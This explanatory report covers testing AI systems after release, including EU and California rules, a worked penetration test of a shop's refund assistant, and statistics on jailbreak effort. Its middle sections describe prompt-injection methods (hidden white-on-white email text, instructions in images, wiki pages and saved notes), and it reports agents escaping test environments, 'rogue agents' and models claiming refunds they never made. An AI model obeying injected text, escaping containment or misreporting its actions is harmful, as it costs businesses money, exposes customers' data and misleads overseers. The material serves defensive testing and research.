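| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Rules differ between places and keep changing | Check each written duty in turn |
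| Large-scale impacts: does it benefit people at large? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any one case | Very little; this needs wider research |

Comparing monitoring logs with test results can also help explain a change in either. Suppose the tutor's logs show twice as many finished essays in May as in April. If the rate in the weekly tests hasn't changed, pupils are most likely asking more insistently as exams approach. If that rate has doubled too, the company should look for a change in the model or its filters. Another advantage of tests in a school is that invented conversations contain no child's private information.

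Rao and colleagues found that the main gap across all six categories is a lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools. Information about failures is also poorly shared. Public incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. This especially weakens event testing, because a company can't retest in response to an incident elsewhere that it hasn't heard about.

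NIST AI 800-4 lists how often to test as an open question, along with what should trigger a new evaluation and when to stop evaluating a model. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not show how often monitoring fails or which schedule works best.

### European law after release

The law requires some providers to keep checking their models. The EU's AI Act has covered providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models, classed as having "systemic risk", to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* summarises it. These duties continue after release, but Article 55 doesn't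 set how often providers must repeat the tests, and they may use their own staff.

The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, which include tools for credit decisions and recruitment, such as a model that scores job applications. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed most of these rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

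Providers of high-risk systems will need a plan for monitoring them once they are on the market. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the plan no longer has to follow a European Commission template. Legal 500 explains that a system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A redesign can therefore bring new legal duties as well as new weaknesses, and the prospect of those duties gives an owner a reason to describe the change as minor.

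Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, a duty that is easy to test after release. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), it applies to any organisation that has developed a chatbot under its own brand, so the tutor's weekly run could check for the notice.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since the same date, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the wider powers that the amendment gave the Commission's AI Office. The office can open investigations, demand information, carry out inspections and accept binding commitments. It can also impose repeated penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements.

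The first large test of these powers may involve Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's model Claude had real internet access because Irregular, the outside testing partner, had misconfigured the test environment.

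The incidents took place in testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act, which exempts some research, doesn't cover models still under test. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replies that the Act will apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the official is right, a badly isolated test could put a developer in breach. Testers should therefore check the isolation before every repeat, even when the test hasn't changed.

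### California and other states

California's Adam's Law is more specific about dates. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties start on 1 July. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. Most of the duties apply only to operators that let children use their products.

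Such an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". A new model version would often qualify, and rewritten hidden instructions might, but the operator makes the first judgement. GovBuddy's summary wrongly calls the assessment annual, but the statute ties it to releases. The law sets no pass mark and lets the operator choose its own tests, but the operator must describe its method and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks.

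Large operators must also have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. They need an extra one before releasing a substantial modification if their own assessment shows an increased risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor examines the operator's controls, policies and records of how it tested its safeguards. The statute does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot, so a behaviour audit would still be useful.

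Two related laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may carry out such audits. Neither law requires a company to get an audit to do business, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading on this point. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and requires them to register from 1 January 2029, also the deadline for the first child safety audits. An executive order in September 2026 brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

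An earlier Californian law, SB 53, requires certain developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report specified critical incidents. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires operators to estimate users' ages. Eichen and Leong note that Adam's Law does too, unless the operator gives every user the protections required for children. Testers in both states may therefore have to find out whether a child can get past the age check.

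The duties in Europe and California differ most in how much they leave to the company:

| Duty | How often | Method | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | No fixed interval | No particular test | Not required |
| AI Act, monitoring of high-risk systems | No fixed interval | The provider's own plan | Not required |
| Adam's Law, risk assessment | Before each new or substantially modified version | The operator chooses and explains | Not required |
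| Adam's Law, test of safety controls | By 1 January 2028, then every two years | Trials with child users and parents | Not required |
| Adam's Law, audit | By 1 January 2029, then every two years and before riskier changes | Review of controls and records | Required |

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of fixed schedules say that people soon work to pass the test instead of making the product safer. At the NIST workshops, one participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Others mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, and the habit of searching only where data is easy to find. Both problems could easily arise with the tutor. After a few months its engineers would know the 60 weekly requests by heart, and could adjust the hidden instructions until those 60 passed while the essay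 trick still worked on other assignments.

The objection is right about tests that never change, but it is weaker against fixed dates. Without fixed dates, somebody has to decide each time whether a change is large enough to test, and that person may also want to avoid delaying a launch. Under Adam's Law, the extra audit before a modification is due only if the operator itself finds that the modification increases risk, whereas the audit every two years is due whatever the operator finds.

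The tutor's company can keep its test dates and make the tests harder to game. It needs some fixed requests to compare one month with the next, but it can hide others from the engineers and let someone outside the product team choose the replacements. It should also record what it did after each failure. If the same failure keeps appearing and nobody has changed anything, the company is wasting its money on the weekly test.

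## Running a penetration test on an application built on a language model

A penetration test of a language model product follows the same order as any other: permission, preparation, attack, proof and clean-up. It differs mainly in that attacks can arrive in any text the model reads, and testers have to show that a successful attack did some damage.

Suppose an online furniture shop has a support assistant that runs on a rented model. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches the shop's internal wiki for policies, writes replies and issues refunds. The shop hires a security firm to find out whether an outsider could use the assistant to take money or private information.

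### Permission and scope

The shop can authorise attacks only on what it controls. It owns the assistant's software, the hidden instructions and the wiki, but a payment company probably runs the refund service and another company supplies the model. The written authorisation should name every system and its owner, and the testers need separate consent for anything the shop doesn't own. The authorisation should also give the dates of the test, the accounts the testers will use, the largest refund they may trigger, and the person to phone if something breaks.

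Somebody should read the model supplier's terms before the test dates are set. These terms often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so the supplier may suspend the account that sends the attacks. If the live assistant uses the same account, the suspension will also shut down the shop's customer support. The shop should ask the supplier in writing what it permits, and give the testers a separate account.

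Many engagements leave the model out of scope. cirosec's *Penetration Testing LLM Web Apps* (2026), a security firm's account of its recent tests, covers only applications that call somebody else's model, because testing a model takes different methods and expertise. A shop whose application can issue refunds, for example, needs to know who can access the refund tool, but has little reason to pay for a study of what information about explosives its supplier's model can produce.

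The OWASP AI Exchange divides a penetration test of an assistant that can take actions into four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure (such as keys, gateways and logs) and messages between agents. The shop has only one agent, so it can skip the fourth layer. The wiki search needs its own tests, from the software that imports pages to the access checks on the results. Testers who want a fuller template can use OWASP's AI Testing Guide, first released in November 2025. It covers the application, model, data and infrastructure, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*.

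The testers and the owner should also agree which results would matter. In the AI Exchange's procedure, testers set aside any attack whose success the owner would accept, but keep it in case the owner becomes less tolerant. The shop may not mind if a customer gets a limerick about sofas, but it would mind a reply that promised a sofa for £1. They should also write down how deeply the testers will examine each part, because the AI Exchange treats any untested part as a finding.

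### A copy of the product, with invented customers

On a copy of the assistant, testers can issue a thousand refunds without moving any money or losing real complaints among fake ones. The results apply to the live product only if the copy has the same model version, hidden instructions, tools and permissions. Copies tend to differ in ways that affect the results. For example, a practice version of the payment service may accept requests that the real one would reject, or the copied wiki may hold only a dozen sample pages. A reasonable compromise is to do most of the work on the copy and then repeat the few important attacks on the live product, using only the testers' own accounts and orders. Testers should also confirm that the copy can't send real emails or payments, since AI agents under test have reached other companies' systems.

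The testers need at least two customer accounts to check whether one customer's data leaks to another, and a junior staff account for the wiki. In each place that should stay private, they plant a marker, an invented string that appears nowhere else. Language models can produce convincing passwords that don't exist, so a plausible secret in a reply proves little, but a marker shows that private text has leaked. In a master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) describes planting ten markers in restricted documents and getting four of them back in a chatbot's answers.

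Before attacking the application, the testers check how it behaves in ordinary use. A valid refund request should succeed and an invalid one should fail. Without this check, they can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

### A map of inputs and actions

The testers then list everything the assistant reads and who can write to it.

| What the assistant reads | Who can put text there |
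|---|---|
| Emails, including subject lines and quoted messages | Anyone with an email address |
| Attachments, such as photos of receipts | Anyone with an email address |
| Customer names and delivery notes | Anyone with a shop account |
| Wiki pages | Staff, contractors and any software that imports pages |
| Results and error messages from tools | The shop, its suppliers, and anyone whose text the tools repeat |
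| Notes saved from earlier conversations | The assistant, and so anyone who has managed to steer it |

Name fields are easy to overlook, and cirosec warns that a profile name can carry a hidden instruction into every conversation that includes it. Images can also carry hidden instructions. cirosec describes how researchers at Brave, a browser company, put faint blue text on a yellow background in a web page. When a user took a screenshot of the page, the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser could read the text and treat it as a command.

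For each action, the map should record what the software permits, regardless of what the hidden instructions say. This includes whether the assistant can email anyone or only the customer who wrote in, whether it can refund any order, and whose access rights it uses when it searches the wiki. Some actions don't look like tools. For example, if staff read the assistant's replies in a browser, the browser may automatically load an image from an address in the reply, and that address can carry customer data to an attacker's server.

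Reading the code and settings is the quickest way to fill in much of this map. For the component that turns a model's answer into a web page, cirosec does this instead of sending batches of attacks to see which ones work.

### The OWASP classes

Testers use the map to decide where to attack, and the OWASP list to check that they haven't forgotten a type of weakness. The table applies the ten classes of the 2026 edition to the shop. The tests and repairs mostly follow the AI Exchange and Ramdan's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2025), a guide from the security firm DeepStrike.

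| Class | What goes wrong | Test | Evidence that counts | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | An outsider's text displaces the shop's instructions | Put harmless instructions in each input on the map | The assistant acts differently when the same email lacks the instruction | Limit what the assistant can do; have a person approve serious actions |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains data its reader has no right to see | From one customer's account, seek another's data | A planted marker in the reply | Check access before data reaches the model |
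| 3. Excessive agency | Tools can do more than the job needs | Send forbidden requests to the tools | A tool carries one out | Remove unneeded tools and rights |
| 4. Supply chain | A model, add-on or library is unsafe, or isn't what its label claims | Check each part's origin, version and signature | A known flaw or a signature that doesn't match | Keep an inventory; fix versions; verify signatures |
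| 5. Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or the model | On a copy, add marked examples by a route an attacker could use | Answers shift towards the added examples | Control who can change the data; watch for altered behaviour |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests set off expensive work | Send long or looping requests, up to an agreed cost | Spending passes the limit and nothing stops it | Cap text length, spending and repeated tool calls |
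| 7. Misinformation | People or software act on a false answer | Ask about policies with known answers | A wrong answer leads to a wrong refund or promise | Tie answers to current sources; verify before acting |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Users extract hidden instructions, tool descriptions or policy rules | Ask for them directly and indirectly | The output matches the real text and helps another attack | Keep secrets and access rules out of the model's input |
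| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index returns forbidden or planted pages | Query the index directly from different accounts | A forbidden page among the results | Enforce access rights inside the index |
| 10. Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output | Have the model produce harmless code or a link to the testers' server | A browser runs the code or contacts the server | Clean the output; restrict what the browser may load |

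An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and the index uses embeddings to find pages by meaning. For the ninth class, the AI Exchange advises testing the index without the model. If the search returns a salary page to a customer's session, the application fails the test even if the model leaves the page out of its answer, because the page has already left its protected area.

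According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners carried three-quarters of the weight in the ranking, and public records of incidents carried the rest. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it so heavily that few clean examples reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed or reported an injection. Misinformation, by contrast, received few votes but had many incidents.

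A vulnerability class's rank is a poor guide to the risk in a particular product. Improper output handling ranked last in 2026, but cirosec regularly finds web pages that would let a model's answer send data to a third party.

OWASP (2025) published a companion list for agents in December 2025. According to Invicti, the original list covers models that are components of an application, while the agent list covers models that act, with their own tools and memory. Testing an assistant that can pay out money requires both lists. Four of the agent classes largely extend classes in the first table: goal hijacking extends prompt injection, tool misuse and identity abuse extend excessive agency, and the supply chain appears on both lists. The other six add new tests.

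| Agent class | What goes wrong | Test | Evidence that counts | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that an outsider has shaped | Have it run a harmless command that leaves a mark | The mark appears on the machine | Run code in an isolated space with few rights |
| Memory and context poisoning | A planted instruction stays in saved notes | Plant a harmless one, then start a new conversation | The new conversation changes | Check what enters memory; make entries expire |
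| Insecure communication between agents | An agent accepts a forged message | Send a message in another agent's name | The recipient acts on it | Verify the sender of each message |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Give one agent a false fact and follow it | Other agents act on the fact | Check facts between steps; stop after repeated errors |
| Exploitation of human trust | A person approves a bad action because the agent makes it look routine or urgent | Put a bad refund in a long queue of good ones | The reviewer approves it | Show reviewers the original evidence; keep queues short |
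| Rogue agents | An agent acts against its purpose | Compare its actions with its task over long runs | Actions that the task didn't call for | Monitor actions; keep a quick way to shut the agent down |

Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) reports that OWASP defines rogue agents as compromised agents that act against their original purpose. A penetration test can show what such an agent could reach, but measuring how often a model misbehaves without an attacker requires a behaviour audit.

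### When a hidden instruction becomes a finding

A tester emails a furniture shop about a scratched chair. At the bottom of the email, the tester hides an instruction to refund a much more expensive order, written in white text on a white background. The shop's assistant reads the instruction and requests that refund through the refund service.

If the refund service does its own checks, it rejects the request because the order doesn't belong to the sender, the goods haven't come back and the money isn't going to the card used to pay for them. The testers should note that an outsider can steer the assistant, but they haven't shown that an outsider can take anything.

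Now suppose the developers connected the assistant to the refund service through a general administrator account that can refund any order to any card. When the same model reads the same email, the shop loses money. The security finding is that the assistant has a permission it should not have, which an attacker would use through the hidden instruction. cirosec often finds such general accounts, because passing each user's rights through to the tools is relatively complicated.

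OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* separates three causes of excessive agency, each with a different fix. If the refund tool can also change customers' bank details, it has excessive functionality, and the shop should remove that function. An account that can refund any order has excessive permissions, so each request should run with the rights of the customer it concerns. If large refunds go through without a person reviewing them, the assistant has excessive autonomy, and the shop should add an approval step. OWASP also recommends that the service receiving a request check it against the rules instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

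Testers can check these permissions without the model by sending forged requests directly to the refund service. This is faster than waiting for an injection to work, and the result doesn't depend on how the model happens to respond. Testers should also try every route to the same data. cirosec cites research on Google's Antigravity code editor, whose settings should have kept the agent out of sensitive files. A hidden instruction in a web page still led the agent to collect credentials by using terminal commands instead of its restricted file reader.

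As with the refunds, the harm from an instruction to copy wiki pages into a reply depends on which pages the assistant can find. The instruction causes a data breach if the assistant can find staff salaries, but does no harm if it can find only the returns policy and other pages that customers may see.

Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a real case close to this one. A retailer let customers upload a photo of a receipt, and its system either paid the refund automatically or sent doubtful cases to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice and got the system to approve a refund immediately. They could bypass the manual review because the model decided which cases went to it.

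### Proving impact and rating severity

Testers should prove impact with as little damage as possible. If a hidden instruction in an email can make an assistant issue refunds, one refund of £1 to a test card is enough to show it. The evidence should include the email, the request the assistant made, the payment record and the result of sending the same email without the hidden instruction. A screenshot of the assistant's message confirming a refund is weak evidence, because models sometimes report actions that never happened.

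A severity rating combines the harm with the likelihood that somebody will cause it. The AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers know the attacks, so likelihood is high wherever outsiders can write to the model directly. An attack by email is therefore likely, since anyone can email the shop. An attack through the wiki would be less likely, because the attacker would first have to get an instruction onto a page unnoticed. For agents, the AI Exchange also considers how much the agent does without human involvement, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can reverse it.

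The same hidden instruction could therefore receive very different ratings:

| What the refund service allows | What the attacker gets | Reasonable rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only refunds that pass its own checks | Nothing; the service rejects the request | Informational |
| Requests that a member of staff must approve | A false request in the queue, which somebody might approve | Low or medium, depending on how carefully staff check |
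| Refunds on the sender's own orders, with no check that the goods came back | Free furniture, one order at a time | High |
| Refunds of any order to any card | The shop's money, without buying anything | Critical |

A low success rate should not reduce the rating much. Suppose the instruction works in 6 of 40 test emails, or 15%. Even with a cap of £200 on each refund, an attacker who sends 100 emails can expect about 15 refunds, worth up to £3,000. The AI Exchange allows a lower rating if the attack sets off an alert and staff can respond in time. The testers should see that happen before they lower the rating.

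Experts can disagree about a flaw's severity even when the facts are well known. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data by sending one crafted email, which the victim didn't need to click on. Ramdan notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The first score counts as critical and the second as high, and many companies set repair deadlines by these bands. The report should therefore explain the reasoning behind each score it gives.

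### Prompt libraries, adaptive attackers and human testers

A fixed prompt library is a collection of known attacks that a program sends one after another. It takes little effort to run and covers many kinds of attack, and because the prompts stay the same, the shop can compare results before and after a repair. But the prompts weren't written to test a furniture shop's refunds. The AI Exchange instructs testers to adapt them to the product, for example by targeting the data it holds, and to pair each one with an automatic check. For the shop, the check should monitor the payment log, because searching the assistant's replies for the word "refund" would miss a payment the assistant didn't mention and would count many harmless apologies.

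An adaptive attacker is a program, usually containing a language model, that reads each response and revises the next attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used several kinds of adaptive attack, including reinforcement learning, automated search and human red teamers, to get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A defence that stops every prompt in a library may still fail against an attacker that adapts.

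Jannawar's thesis compares a library of 279 prompts with an adaptive attacker on three versions of a chatbot built for the purpose. About 40% of the library's prompts at least possibly succeeded against the version with basic instructions, 14% against a version with stricter instructions, and 20% against one that also searched documents. The adaptive attacker succeeded against every version within three to five rounds of revision.

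These results are weak evidence that the adaptive method is better. It ran only once against each version, and the two methods were scored differently. A judge model classified the library's results, while the adaptive method achieved a "breakthrough" if it scored at least 0.85 out of 1 on an automatic formula, in which leaked information counted for a quarter. Jannawar describes the adaptive attacker as defeating targets that had resisted the library, although the library had already succeeded 34 times against the stricter version. The library's outcome counts also add up to far fewer than 279. The thesis also compares the tools with manual testing, but mostly describes what the author expected to happen.

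Jannawar warns that if an automated tool sends requests too quickly, the target starts returning errors, which the tool may score as refusals, discarding an attack that would have worked. Testers should check the raw responses before trusting a clean result.

Human testers are slow and expensive, but they can work out which outcomes would most harm the business. A tester who learns that doubtful receipts go to manual review will try to avoid that review, a goal that a general attack library doesn't include. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* describes the security firm's service as primarily manual, while Kroll combines consultants with language models that attack other models.

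For the furniture shop, it makes sense to run the library first, which may take only a day and will find the obvious problems. People can then work through the map, and an adaptive attacker can keep trying wherever the testers think a successful attack would be serious. The testers should include email threads as well as single emails, because the AI Exchange warns that an agent that resists one message may give way over a longer exchange. To test the wiki, they should use the normal editor to add a page containing a harmless instruction, confirm that the search returns the page, and then check whether the assistant obeys the instruction. Otherwise, they could mistake a page that never reached the model for an attack that the model resisted.

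### Clean-up

After the test, the testers reverse any refunds on the live product, close their accounts, cancel their keys and remove the pages they planted. Deleting a wiki page may not remove it from the search index or from stored copies of earlier results, so they should then search for its marker. They should also clear the assistant's saved notes, because a planted instruction left there can affect real customers for months.

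If the testers come across real customer data, they tell the shop and delete their copies as the contract requires. The shop should store the successful attacks securely so that it can repeat them after the repairs.

### From HOUYI to the findings of 2026

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, began by trying known attacks on ten commercial products, such as chatbots, writing assistants and code tools. They added a command to the input, used line breaks or similar characters to separate it from the rest, or told the model to ignore what came before. They tried each attack five times and had partial success with only two products. Some products treated user input as material to analyse, so they analysed the command instead of following it. Others required a fixed format, or timed out before displaying a result.

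The team then built HOUYI, a tool that uses a language model to work out what a product does and to design an attack for it. Each attack combined text that suited the product's normal use, a separator that made the model treat the earlier instructions as finished, and the attacker's own request. HOUYI revised the attack based on the response. It succeeded against 31 of 36 real applications (86%). Ten of the vendors, including Notion, which makes a widely used note-taking product, confirmed the findings.

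Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it stole the product's hidden instructions or used its model for unrelated work at the vendor's expense. They left out attacks through outside documents, and neither result necessarily exposes a customer's data. The study therefore shows how easily outsiders could redirect applications in 2023, but not that 31 companies were open to a serious breach. A tester today would want to know what each application was permitted to do.

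By 2026, security firms were testing products with many more permissions. Kroll completed over 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025 and frequently found prompt injection. Its testers bypassed the injection filter on an online pharmacy's assistant and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs. They also found that a health insurance app could produce a personalised guide containing malicious code, which an attacker might have used to steal health data.

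cirosec reports similar weaknesses, including hidden instructions in internal document stores and external websites. It also notes a partial defence on large platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude, where a smaller, hardened model first summarises a web page and the main model sees only the summary. An injection then has to survive the summary. Both firms sell penetration tests and neither reports how many clients had each flaw, so their accounts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

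### How an engagement goes wrong

A tester who uses only the chat box may miss the most dangerous inputs. At the furniture shop, for example, customers don't have a chat box, and the hidden instruction arrives by email. The AI Exchange points out that many failures in document search come from faulty settings, such as access rights that don't carry over from the original files, and prompting alone won't reliably reveal these. The scope can also be too narrow because the client doesn't know which AI features are active in its software. cirosec finds that many organisations lack a complete list.

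Testers can also stop too early, by trying each attack only once and so missing those that work some of the time.

At the other extreme, some reports present every odd answer as a breach. If the shop's assistant insults a customer, the shop will want to know, but nobody has gained access to anything. Liu and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when a code assistant produced the words they had asked for inside some web code. They treated the result as weak evidence because the product was meant to write web code. A good test for each finding is to name who gained what data, money or control. If nobody gained any, the finding usually belongs in a separate list of behaviour problems, some of which are serious, such as wrong advice about drugs.

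Testers who concentrate on the model can overlook ordinary web flaws. cirosec often finds a missing or badly configured content security policy, a setting that tells the browser which outside servers it may contact. Testers usually treat this as a minor problem on an ordinary website, but in one of cirosec's tests it let a manipulated assistant send customers' email addresses to an outside server by putting them in an image's web address. Software that opens attachments also needs the usual checks, and so do the logs, because an agent that can alter its own logs could hide an attack.

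A report can also list forty successful phrasings of one attack as forty findings. The shop may then block those phrasings and assume it has fixed the problem, even though the refund account can still pay any card. TrustedSec recommends identifying the root cause as well as the individual findings. In the shop's case, this would replace the forty entries with a single finding that the assistant needs an account with fewer rights.

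## Measuring how much effort it takes to break the safeguards

A security firm can tell the furniture shop exactly which permission to remove. Safeguards against harmful answers can rarely be fixed so precisely, because someone can eventually jailbreak nearly every model. Asking only whether a chatbot can be jailbroken therefore doesn't distinguish one that a teenager can break in five minutes from one that takes skilled people a month. It is more useful to measure how many attempts, how much money or how many hours a jailbreak takes, since that can show which of two products is harder to misuse, or whether a new filter has made any difference.

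*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held in the spring of 2025, in which participants competed for money by trying to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised it, and the UK AI Security Institute hosted it. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models across 44 scenarios in about a month, and more than 62,000 attacks succeeded. Every model failed at least once in each of four categories, which included breaches of confidentiality and prohibited actions, so a yes-or-no test would have given all 22 the same result.

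Success rates did differ between models, ranging from 1.5% to 6.7%. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust, and a model's size and general ability had little connection with its success rate. But The Decoder also gives an average of 12.7%, which is above that range, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks is only 3.4%. These figures must have different denominators, so comparing any of them with results from another test could be badly misleading.

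The organisers kept 4,700 of the best attack prompts as a benchmark. On a subset of these, a single try worked in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and ten tries were enough in nearly all of them. These high rates apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven prompts. The models are now old (the most secure was Claude 3.7 Sonnet), but the gap between one try and ten is a good reason to ask first how many attempts the attacker had.

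### Success over many attempts

If each attempt to get an essay out of the homework tutor succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the formula behind the earlier example of 392 tries. It rises quickly with the number of attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
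|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 26% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A safeguard that fails on only 0.5% of attempts can still be easy to break with automation. Few pupils would make 1,000 attempts at one essay, but a short program could do so overnight and would almost certainly succeed. The average number of attempts needed for a first success is 1/*p*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt, or 200 in this case. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* includes the number of attempts when it reports prompt injection results from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, giving them as the share compromised "within 15 attacks".

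Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. It overestimates when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success on half of the assignments, and the tutor always refuses the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but after 1,000 attempts the attacker has essays for only half of the assignments, while the formula gives 99%. Small variations on one idea also tend to fail together, so each new variation adds little. The provider may also suspend the account long before the thousandth attempt.

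An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next request becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt. Once the attacker finds a method that works, they can reuse it on other requests with almost no extra effort.

A tester can avoid most of this trouble by measuring success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from a single rate. For the tutor, the tester might make up to 100 attempts on each of 50 assignments and record the attempt on which the tutor first produced the essay. The company can then see how many assignments produced an essay within one, ten and 100 attempts. It should also state whether the attacker could learn from earlier attempts, because the results apply only to that kind of attacker.

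The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of effort. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out that a success rate at a fixed number of attempts ignores how much computation each attack uses. This can differ by orders of magnitude, since an attacker may use a large model to prepare every request or no model at all. They propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. This makes automated attacks comparable even when prices change, though it would be a poor measure of an attack that takes a person a week of thought.

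### What a clean run proves

If the tutor resists every attempt, its measured success rate is zero, but the real rate may not be. To find how high it could be, suppose the real rate is *p* and ask how likely *n* failures in a row would be. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, attacks on the tutor could still have a success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts, which is one reason testers automate this work.

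The bound covers only attempts of the kind the tester made. Repeating one prompt 300 times gives very little evidence about other prompts. If the 300 attempts were ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and the wordings of an idea always failed together, the tester has in effect made ten attempts. The upper bound on the share of ideas that work is then about 26%. Scoring errors also weaken the result. If a judge model misses a quarter of successful attacks, the bound after 300 attempts with no recorded successes rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

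If all 300 attempts fail, the tutor's company could accurately report that result, with the date and the name of the collection the attempts came from, and add that such attempts might still succeed up to 1% of the time.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The non-profit FAR.AI has tried to estimate how much money it takes to break models' safeguards. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard of safeguards with tests of four leading models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports several hundred thousand prompts and costs of $58 to more than $14,000 to break a model.

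The tests covered requests for help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack only if it was "universal", meaning that it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain. This excludes lucky single successes. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can keep asking follow-up questions, which a complicated project would probably require.

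Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, explain how the team searched. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Trying all 1,500 on the full set of 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so each combination had to pass three stages for each model and domain:

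1. It faced eight requests from the domain and had to succeed on at least four. This stage alone took 240,000 trials across the four models.
2. It faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. It faced all 72 requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least 75%.

A response counted as a jailbreak based on three automated scores, which measured whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the scoring had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

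Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) worked universally, compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). A cost estimate based on random search is therefore a poor guide to what an experienced attacker would pay.

Timm and colleagues also asked each question ten times without a jailbreak. This was enough to get at least one harmful answer from Grok 4.5 on 15 of the 360 requests, from Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and from Claude on none.

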